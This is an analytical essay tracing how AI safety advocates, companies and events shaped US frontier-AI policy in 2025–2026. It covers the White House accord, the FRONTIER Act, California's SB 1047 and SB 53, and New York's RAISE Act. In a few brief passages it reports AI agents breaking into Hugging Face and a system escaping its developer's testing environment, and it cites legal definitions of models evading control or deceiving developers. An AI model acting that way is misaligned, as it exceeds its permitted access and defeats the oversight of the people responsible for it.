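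Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting. Two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). All the sources are anonymous, but two news organisations found several of them independently.

On 29 September Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. The signatories promised four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

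1. controls that monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also has no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts what Trump called "self-policing" with the government scrutiny in the June order. However, the accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

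The AI accord originally had no deadlines, but officials and the signatories agreed on some on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that same date.

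Safety advocates had long asked for outside audits, and both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act included them, so Zuckerberg almost certainly knew of the idea. But the accord's four layers also resemble how public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. Meta has had a similar arrangement for privacy since its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An executive could therefore have designed the accord without reading a safety group's proposal.

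The advocates may have influenced the accord less directly. A company facing several bills that would make audits compulsory has a reason to offer voluntary ones first. If that was the motive, the advocates helped cause the accord by making the alternative look worse, though the accord has no legal force. Zuckerberg's conversation with Johnson is consistent with this, but nobody has published what either man said about particular bills.

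### Events, companies and ideas already in use

Events explain the timing in 2026 much better than any new campaign by safety advocates does. The administration changed course within weeks of the Mythos announcement. The accord's promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" also fits the breach of Hugging Face that OpenAI had disclosed in July.

The Mythos shock was not purely external, however, because Anthropic chose to hold the model back and explain why in public. Another developer might have done neither. Anthropic's critics would call the announcement marketing and its supporters would call it caution, but in either case the credit or blame goes first to the company.

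Company influence best explains why the measures were weak, because executives lobbied against the May order and one of them drafted the accord. Both measures were voluntary, although advocates like Carson were asking for a legal duty.

Earlier advocacy probably mattered most by giving CAISI a head start in testing unreleased models. Without that head start, officials could still have turned to the NSA, as they largely did, and some kind of cyber review would probably have followed. But the review might have started months later, and companies might have been more reluctant to give early access to their models. The advocates' more specific proposals, such as compute thresholds and mandatory reporting, were much less successful.

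## Influence in Congress without a frontier AI law

Congress enacted no law on frontier models in this period, so safety advocates could make a difference there only by putting a subject on the agenda, supplying text for bills that never passed, or stopping bills they opposed. Their contribution to a bill's text is the easiest of these to check. A place on the agenda is weaker evidence of influence, because introducing a bill is easy for a member of Congress. Stopping a bill can matter more than either, but only if the bill would otherwise have passed, and a failed bill usually has many opponents who can each claim credit for its defeat.

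### From licensing to audits

In autumn 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI, including one on catastrophic risks. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop the most advanced models. Jeff Alstott of RAND and Sam Altman had proposed licensing to Congress that spring, Altman before the subcommittee that Blumenthal and Hawley led. The framework could therefore have come from either of them or both.

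Later bills moved away from licensing. In December 2024 a bipartisan group led by Senator Mitt Romney introduced S. 5616, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed mandatory Energy Department testing of advanced models. Committees in both chambers had also approved bills in 2024 to write the AI Safety Institute into law, but neither bill passed.

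By 2026 the leading House proposal relied on private auditors. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the proposal gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release. Congress had kept discussing the safety advocates' subject for three years, but the main bill no longer included their most demanding request. There is little public evidence that safety groups helped draft the earlier proposals, but much better evidence that they helped draft the 2026 bills.

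### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) credits Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, with forcing the vote. She had first made a deal with Ted Cruz, who was leading the push for the moratorium. The deal would have shortened it to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and people's voices and likenesses. Child-safety groups and others objected that the exemptions were too weak, and she abandoned the deal about a day later.

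Several opponents of the moratorium had more standing with Republican senators than any safety group did. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it in May, and 17 Republican governors did the same in late June. Broadband Breakfast attributes the moratorium's defeat to arguments by worker and consumer advocates that states would lose protections they were already using.

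The Senate opposed the moratorium less strongly than the margin suggests. Even Cruz voted to remove it, presumably because he saw that it would fail. The amendment needed only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. If all 47 Democrats and independents voted for removal, four Republicans were enough. Blackburn and Hawley had already objected in public, so only two more were needed. Seventeen Republican governors had also publicly opposed the measure.

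The Senate would therefore probably have removed the moratorium without the safety groups. Encode says it built the coalition, and it may have done real work, but the coalition had far more votes than it needed. Safety advocates still gained a good deal, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act had not yet become law and a ten-year ban could have made both unenforceable.

Safety advocates were also the coalition members whom the others could most easily abandon. Blackburn's deal with Cruz would have protected some of the laws her allies wanted but not rules on frontier models. If its exemptions had been stronger, child-safety groups and musicians might have accepted it, and safety advocates would have had to continue the fight with fewer allies.

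### The defence bill and the price of preemption

Late in 2025, Republicans tried to put a similar block on state laws into the annual defence bill, then dropped it. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, some Republicans had looked for a compromise that would let states protect children and prevent fraud. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies, who had "long-term frontier-model risks" as one of several priorities, also opposed the block. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the defence bill passed with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Trump then tried to restrain the states by executive order.

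Party leaders removed the block before a vote, so there is no roll call to analyse. Advocates may have had more influence in this private bargaining than in the Senate vote, but the same governors and legislators were still objecting.

After the two defeats, supporters of preemption had to offer more in return. Industry lobbyists and parts of the White House came to favour a compromise after the repeated failures, according to a summary of POLITICO's *The Hill Republican who could get a deal on AI*. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how Representative Jay Obernolte, who in 2025 had supported a moratorium that would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing", backed compulsory safety frameworks and outside audits a year later. To the extent that safety groups helped defeat preemption in 2025, they also helped bring about these concessions in 2026.

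### The June draft

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Most of its 269 pages covered subjects other than safety, such as research, education and jobs. The safety sections proposed duties for frontier developers and a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model.

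Much of the trouble came from that phrase, which Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who calls himself "an AI safety guy", could not find in any existing preemption law, so nobody could be sure how courts would read it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office acknowledged the phrase would cover California's AB 2013. That law, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, has little to do with catastrophic risk.

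Trahan faced pressure from several groups. Mollenkamp reported that ARI had called preemption a "generational mistake" and run advertisements aimed at her in Massachusetts. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that progressives in the state also objected. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter on 16 June opposing the draft's freeze on their laws.

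### Seven weeks of changes

The sponsors then split the draft into several bills. The safety sections became H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced on 23 July. The table compares this bill with Bullock's and Broadband Breakfast's descriptions of the June draft.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model | New duties on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting |
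| How long | Three years | No end date |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors at least every six months | A yearly compliance audit for large developers; for the very largest, also a licensed assessor reporting at least every six months |
| Power to stop a model | None before release | The Commerce Secretary may suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Federal office in charge | CAISI, moved out of NIST, with $100 million a year | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

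The yearly audit covers only whether a company has followed its safety framework, so a company with a poor framework could still pass. The licensed assessor also judges whether the framework is good enough, which the bill defines as keeping a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk.

Some of the changes closely match what safety advocates had asked for. In an essay, Bullock had proposed "one-to-one preemption", in which Congress would displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting only where it supplied federal ones. The July bill names the same three areas. This does not prove that he caused the change, because some commentators already thought the June draft would preempt only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Rep. Lori Trahan's office described the July clause as aimed at those laws, so the sponsors may have just written their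 original intention more clearly.

Better evidence comes from *What They're Saying*, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office published a few days later with comments from the groups themselves. The office attributes the bill's narrower preemption and sharper audit rules to seven weeks of feedback. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) says the bill "incorporates a lot of the feedback" on the draft, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, credits the sponsors with taking criticism seriously. The office chose these comments to promote the bill, but they still show that safety groups advised on its text. Anton Leicht, who had warned the movement against harmful victories, called the bill "actually worth going for".

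The nonprofit Fathom (2026) makes the most specific claim of authorship, saying it "developed and championed" the bill's model of independent verifiers. The claim is plausible because the system is unusual. The government licenses competing private assessors, can revoke their licences, and protects them from most lawsuits. However, the June draft already had licensed assessors, so Fathom's influence on that part must have come before the seven weeks of public comment.

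Advocates got only part of what they wanted. Bullock had complained that the June draft might not require a company to act on an auditor's findings. The July bill requires the company to explain within 14 days how it will respond, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate. A company that reports on time can still ignore much of the advice, because the bill sets no direct penalty for inadequate safeguards. Fathom wanted the government to be able to intervene before a catastrophe is imminent. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the preemption had become permanent and that companies would still decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model.

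The bill also omits CAISI. The June draft would have given the office a permanent basis in law and roughly ten times its current budget. The July bill sets no comparable budget and gives the regulatory powers to an official appointed by the Commerce Secretary. Dividing the draft among committees may partly explain the omission, since the House Science Committee oversees NIST. Passing the FRONTIER Act as introduced would not protect CAISI from another reorganisation.

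### Definitions taken from California

Bullock found that some transparency provisions in the June draft were "lifted almost verbatim" from California's SB 53. The July bill keeps much of that language. The table compares the bill's main definitions with those in SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces in part.

| Term | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk: scale | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same |
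| Catastrophic risk: weapons | "Expert-level" help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help that "is not publicly available"; adds cyber weapons |
| Catastrophic risk: autonomous acts | Cyberattacks, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them | Same |
| Catastrophic risk: control | A model evades its developer's or user's control | Same |
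| Exclusions | Public information; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute | Same |
| Foundation model | Trained on broad data, general in output, adaptable to many tasks | Same, with a link to interstate commerce |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations, including later modifications | Same |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
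| Critical safety incident | Stolen weights or loss of control, if someone is hurt or killed | Stolen weights or loss of control, even if nobody is hurt |

The last two rows matter most in practice. A company that spends billions on training before it sells much could escape California's revenue test but not the federal one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody was reported hurt, so the breach would probably not count as a loss of control under SB 53, though it could under the federal definition.

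Other wording in the July federal bill came through other states. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents matches New York's law, while California allows 15 days. Illinois, Bullock notes, requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", and the July bill uses the same words. The amended text from the New York State Senate defines a frontier developer partly by "the technical specifications found in" another subdivision, and the July bill has nearly the same awkward phrase.

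The federal version of that phrase refers to "subsection (l)", which does not exist. The bill numbers its definitions, but "frontier model" is the twelfth, and l is the twelfth letter. Someone apparently converted an earlier text that used letters, as California statutes do. This supports the view that the sponsors built on state-style text, although it doesn't show who gave it to them.

Safety advocates can claim indirect credit for the federal text, because Encode and other groups sponsored SB 53 before Congress copied from it. The copying is also consistent with company influence, since the federal sponsors may have chosen these provisions because companies had come to accept similar ones. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

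### After the election

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and that the sponsors might combine it with the other parts of the draft for a floor vote in December. Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a record dated 9 September, shows no action after the bill went to committee on the day it was introduced. The bill had not had a floor vote by early December.

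Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a new version that replaced the ban on new state duties with floor preemption. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

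The election probably explains the timing of this rewrite. Trahan had accepted preemption to win Republican support in a Republican House, and from January she would need that support less. Safety groups had pushed for weaker preemption all year, but so had state lawmakers, progressives and privacy campaigners. AVERI's published request in July was also for less than a floor. It asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

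Democrats have not settled who will control AI policy in the new Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. They plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly after AI incidents. A caucus cannot approve legislation, so for now this one mainly shows that members are interested in AI.

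The dispute over preemption also continues. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA asked for a single national approach, while Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Incidents and the content of the bills

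Events did more than advocates to bring the sponsors together. According to Bullock, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan wrote that the Mythos announcement in April moved her to support a joint bill. The power to suspend models appeared only after the Trump administration used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model, a decision Bullock criticised as improvised and lacking due process. The July bill gives developers a hearing within weeks and lets federal officials restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's own procedure. The change looks like a response to the June episode, though the sponsors may have had other reasons.

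The Hugging Face breach became public only a day before the bill was printed on 22 July, but it gave the sponsors a better argument. In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a system that had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week" as a reason for the bill.

Without the safety groups, members of Congress would probably still have proposed a bill on frontier models in 2026, because Mythos had alarmed members of both parties, but the bill might well have been narrower. Trump's order of 2 June, also prompted by Mythos, dealt mainly with cyberattacks and left participation voluntary. Two days later, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that made safety frameworks compulsory and also covered biological weapons and harmful autonomous behaviour. They could copy from state laws, the first of which safety advocates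 had helped write.

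## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53

The first of those state laws was California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Exactly a year earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Safety advocates sponsored both bills, and they can argue that the first bill's defeat led to SB 53.

### An outline, a bill and a veto

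Wiener started in September 2023 with SB 294, an "intent bill", which describes a future law without creating any duties. Under the plan in his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, developers would test their most advanced models, tell the state how they would respond to any dangers they found, and face "strong liability" for damage from foreseeable risks. The outline left "frontier" models undefined, according to Akin's *California Senate Bill 294*. It also called on companies to practise "responsible scaling", a phrase that appears in the name of Anthropic's safety policy. Wiener's office and Anthropic probably drew on the same discussions.

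Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, with a compute threshold taken from Biden's executive order. He told POLITICO that he wanted to act before AI caused serious harm, which lawmakers had failed to do with social media. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, already opposed the bill. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), dated 20 May, Wiener told developers that he was eager to work with them and that more than three months remained for amendments. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 the next day.

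He made large changes to the bill on 15 August in response to advice from industry, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. One change removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office. The final bill still had a Board of Frontier Models, which would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model.

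Opposition continued after the amendments. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. OpenAI argued that the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to the law firm Linklaters. Members of California's delegation in Congress, including the former speaker Nancy Pelosi, also took the unusual step of intervening publicly. They had reason to, because SB 1047 would probably have become the de facto national standard, according to Covington & Burling's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024).

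Newsom gave two main reasons for his veto in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." He also committed to finding a path forward, "including legislation and regulation".

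### What the sponsors did

In California, a bill's sponsors help write it, and they usually recruit supporters and argue for it in letters and at hearings. They have no vote, and only the bill's author can agree to amendments. Encode sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored only SB 1047. Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 53 with Encode.

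In a letter, Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, matched four parts of the bill to passages in the report by Newsom's experts. It also identified the sentence that "forms the basis" for one numbered clause, which requires a developer to explain why it decided to release a model. The letter doesn't prove that the group wrote the clause, but its staff clearly knew where the wording came from.

Many of SB 53's supporters came from outside AI safety advocacy, including the state labour federation, privacy groups and parents' organisations. Bruce Reed, who had led the work on Biden's executive order, supported the bill as head of AI at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group.

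### The governor's experts

On the day of the veto, Newsom named Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to help develop safeguards for AI. He also told state agencies to expand their work on catastrophic risks (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Safety advocates had little reason to expect help from a group led by Li. Fortune (2024) reported that she had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047 and that her AI company had raised $230 million.

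Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 as another statement of intent, before the working group had finished its work. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentioned the group's findings as a possible basis for the law. By late March the bill had concrete provisions to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and to start planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Both provisions had been in SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records no timely opposition to this version, and the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on 28 May.

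The working group published its final report on 17 June. The group endorsed no bill, but it recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and let outsiders evaluate their models. It also recommended stronger protection for whistleblowers. It wrote that evidence of some dangers, including models helping novices with weapons and escaping control, had grown since its March draft. Because an opponent of SB 1047 led the group, its recommendations on several of that bill's subjects are more persuasive than the same advice from a safety group would have been.

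Wiener added disclosure and incident reporting to SB 53 three weeks later. On 16 July he agreed to further amendments from the Assembly's privacy committee, including mandatory audits.

### Three versions compared

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill in July and again in September, both times under the title *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Both analyses also summarise SB 1047. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows no amendments after 5 September, so the second analysis describes the text that Newsom signed.

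| | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53 with the July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million to train; also large computing clusters | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in yearly revenue | Basic duties for any developer above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
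| Main duties | Adopt safety protocols before training; be able to shut a model down; never release one that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety protocol, a report on each new model, and assessments of risks from internal use | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; send summaries of internal-use risks to the state in confidence |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
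| Incident reports | Required | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; stolen model weights count even if nobody is hurt | Same deadlines; stolen weights count only if someone is killed or hurt |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees whose work concerns safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for repeat violations | From $10,000 for minor violations to $10 million for the worst repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
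| Liability for harm | The attorney general could seek damages, including punitive damages | None added | None added |

The 2026 starting date for SB 1047's audits comes from another copy of the encyclopedia entry.

The largest concessions came between the veto and July 2025, so counting only the later amendments would understate how much safety advocates lost. By July, Wiener had dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, its shutdown requirement and its damages. SB 1047 would have set outcomes that companies had to achieve, while even the July version of SB 53 mostly required them to publish what they had decided to do.

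SB 53's penalties are much smaller than those proposed in SB 1047. For a model with computing costs of $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a repeat. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company subject to all of the law's duties.

### The amendments of September

In July, committee staff had argued for audits by comparing self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. They chose 2030 as the start date because few firms could yet do such audits. The audits would only have checked whether a company followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to check. Wiener removed this limited requirement before the final votes.

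The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million was less one-sided. The July text reserved the $10 million maximum for companies that knowingly created a serious danger more than once. For a late report that endangered nobody, it capped the fine at $10,000 and gave first offenders 30 days to fix the problem. The signed law has no such grace period, and its single $1 million maximum also covers late reports, although the amount must depend on how serious the violation is. Trade associations complained about a possible million-dollar fine for a paperwork error.

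The July text set the revenue threshold at $100 million, the same figure Anthropic had published on 7 July in its own proposal for a transparency law, nine days before the committee hearing. Raising the threshold to $500 million also had mixed effects. The signed law exempts a developer earning $300 million from publishing a safety framework. But it requires a developer earning $50 million to publish basic facts about its models and report serious incidents if it trains a model above the compute threshold. Under the July text, that smaller developer would have had no duties.

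Other changes clearly weakened the bill. The July version required a company to tell the state when a model first reached a danger level that the company itself had defined, which would have warned officials before any harm occurred. The signed law omits this requirement. It also omits the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department recommends updates, which take effect only if the legislature acts on them.

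### Who asked for the cuts

According to the committee's September analysis, Wiener narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but the analysis does not identify which opponent's concerns prompted each cut. To find out, the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener for documents about his contacts with industry. He did not respond, and legislative officials declined to release them. California's Legislative Open Records Act exempts lawmakers' correspondence, so the public may never learn who proposed removing the audits.

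In their last letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but still asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, clearer limits on responsibility for models that other companies modify, and no special whistleblower rules for AI. Wiener did not amend the bill again, so they got none of these changes. The trade associations evidently had some influence on the bill but could not dictate its final text.

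They also wanted the law to cover small developers with powerful models, and cited the working group's warning against thresholds based on company size. Including small developers might have made the law harder to pass, since they would have had a reason to fight it.

Some amendments may also have come from Anthropic, which spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53 before endorsing it, according to the Public Press. Spending records don't show what its lobbyists asked for. Newsom's staff could have set conditions too, since Wiener needed the governor's signature and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. Industry pressure is the most likely explanation for the cuts as a group, but without the correspondence, nobody outside the legislature can attribute a particular cut to one company.

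The Assembly passed the final SB 53 bill 59 to 7, and the Senate agreed 29 to 8. The main difficulty for supporters was finding a version that Newsom would sign, since legislators had already passed the much stronger SB 1047.

### Whether the first bill caused the second

The veto almost certainly led Newsom to create the working group. He announced the group the same day, as his alternative to the bill, and *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes it as following from the veto. Newsom had already ordered agencies in September 2023 to study AI threats to the state's infrastructure, so he might have consulted experts anyway. But without SB 1047 he would have had much less reason to ask them about rules for the largest models.

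The working group's effect on SB 53 is harder to measure. The July amendments came soon after the group's report, and Encode AI (2025) said the amendments drew on its recommendations. But much of the bill's content predated the report. The March version, nearly three months before the final report, already defined a critical risk in terms of weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and models that evade control. The compute threshold, the safety protocols and CalCompute all came from SB 1047. The signed law also departs from the report by omitting outside evaluation and using a revenue threshold. Committee staff wrote in July that the bill included the group's "major provisions and recommendations", but in September they wrote that it included "some" of them.

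The report therefore probably did more to make the bill acceptable than to supply its wording. Because the bill followed advice from his own experts, Newsom could sign it without admitting that his veto had been a mistake. The signed law still focuses on the largest models, which was the feature he criticised most in 2024. He must have cared more about something else, most likely the lighter duties, the experts' support or the weaker opposition from companies.

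Wiener was also unlikely to drop the subject. In his office's statement on the veto, he said he looked forward to engaging with the working group in the legislature the next year, and he introduced SB 53 five months before the group published its final report. SB 1047 could have led to SB 53 even if the report had been useless, because the earlier bill left an author, a sponsor and a text to start from.

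### What companies and the governor already wanted

The best argument against giving the campaign much credit is that SB 53 required little that leading companies were not already doing. Two of the bill's sponsors, Encode and Secure AI Project, made this point themselves. Encode described the bill as writing companies' voluntary commitments into law, and Secure AI Project called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Sponsors have a reason to make a bill sound modest, but Anthropic also wrote in its letter of support that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. It contrasted them with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

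Anthropic's examples, however, were published safety policies and reports on new models, which companies could have kept publishing without accepting the law's other requirements. The law also required companies to report serious incidents to the state, gave some employees legal protection, and penalized companies that broke their promises. Wiener's office said it was the first law in the world to require disclosure when a model deceives its developer in a way that substantially raises the risk of catastrophe.

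Anthropic also supported turning a voluntary practice into law because, it warned, competition could otherwise tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. SB 53 only partly prevents this, because each company writes its own framework. A company that wants weaker safeguards can rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version within 30 days, explain the change and follow the new version.

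The companies' practices were not wholly independent of the campaign either. Wiener claimed that the fight over SB 1047 had "forced" major developers to be specific about their protections. This may be true of some of them, but the campaign cannot have caused the promises of safety tests that leading companies made to the White House in July 2023, before he had published even his outline.

Newsom had his own reasons to want a law. He had told the public that safety protocols were necessary, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he promised to work with legislators on one in the next session. A second veto would have made that promise look empty. The law also let him present California as a national leader, and in January 2026 he called it "a template for the nation". But part of his interest came from SB 1047, because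 he made the promise when he vetoed that bill.

### An illustration with numbers

How much the campaign mattered depends on what California would have done if nobody had introduced SB 1047. The figures below are assumptions to illustrate the reasoning. They give the probability, as someone might have judged it at the start of 2024, that California would enact a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models by the end of 2025.

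| Without the SB 1047 campaign | Low assumption | High assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A legislator pursues such a bill in 2025 | 25% | 75% |
| If so, the legislature passes it | 60% | 80% |
| If it passes, Newsom signs it | 40% | 70% |
| Chance of a law by the end of 2025 | 6% | 42% |

Each result in the last row is the product of the three figures above it. If California's chance of having such a law in 2025 was 70% with the campaign, since Newsom might have vetoed both bills, then the campaign raised that chance by 64 percentage points on the low assumption and 28 on the high one. On the low assumption, the state would almost certainly have had no such law that year without the campaign. On the high assumption, the effect is still large, but the state would have had a fair chance of acting anyway.

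If 2026 and 2027 each offered the same chance of a law as 2025, the high assumption would give about an 80% chance of a law by the end of 2027 without the campaign. In that case, the campaign mostly brought the law forward by a year or two. The low assumption would give only a 17% chance, so California would probably still have no such law by then without the campaign.

The record fits the low assumption better. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills the same season he vetoed SB 1047, and Linklaters says they dealt with faked images, watermarks, misinformation, and the protection of children and workers. California was clearly eager to regulate AI but had not enacted a law on catastrophic risk. The companies' voluntary practices made a light law easier to accept, though most of the large developers were not asking the state for one. A 15 or 20% chance of such a law without the campaign seems reasonable,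 which would put the campaign's effect at 50 percentage points or more.

That estimate covers the whole campaign, including Wiener. His outside sponsors deserve a smaller share of the credit, because he gave his own reason for acting and might have written some kind of bill without them. How much smaller depends partly on who helped him with the 2023 outline, and there is little public record of that. The estimate also covers only whether a law passed, not what it contained. The sponsors of SB 1047 had asked for audits, damages and a ban on releasing dangerous models, and the law that passed included none of them.

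## New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after New York's legislators had agreed to amend it. The chapter amendment would remove the act's ban on releasing dangerous AI models, which was still in the text she signed, and most of the other provisions that went further than SB 53. California's advocates had lost a similar ban when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

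### A legislator who could draft his own bill

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, wrote the bill, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. Bores has a master's degree in machine learning and worked at the software company Palantir and then at startups, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. He told Transformer he acted because AI companies had not lived up to the spirit of their 2023 commitments to the White House. He gave the leading companies a draft around autumn 2024 and another that December, and some responded in detail.

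There is little public evidence of what safety groups contributed to the RAISE Act. TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode worked on both the RAISE Act and SB 1047, but not what he did. His colleague Adam Billen publicly supported the bill, according to IAPP, and Encode lists it among the laws it helped pass. The printed bill names only legislators as sponsors, so it doesn't show which outside groups helped, if any.

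The March 2025 bill, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), closely resembled SB 1047. It had the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", yearly outside audits, and whistleblower protection that extended to contractors and unpaid advisers. Its maximum fines were 5% of computing costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones, half the percentages in SB 1047. Bores left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, which describes an earlier draft, reports that he hoped to answer the objections that had stopped the California bill.

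Safety advocates therefore have a stronger claim to indirect than to direct credit. SB 1047 was public, and a legislator with Bores's training could have adapted it without Encode's help. Without SB 1047, he would have had to start from the voluntary White House commitments. He might still have written a bill, but it would probably have been weaker.

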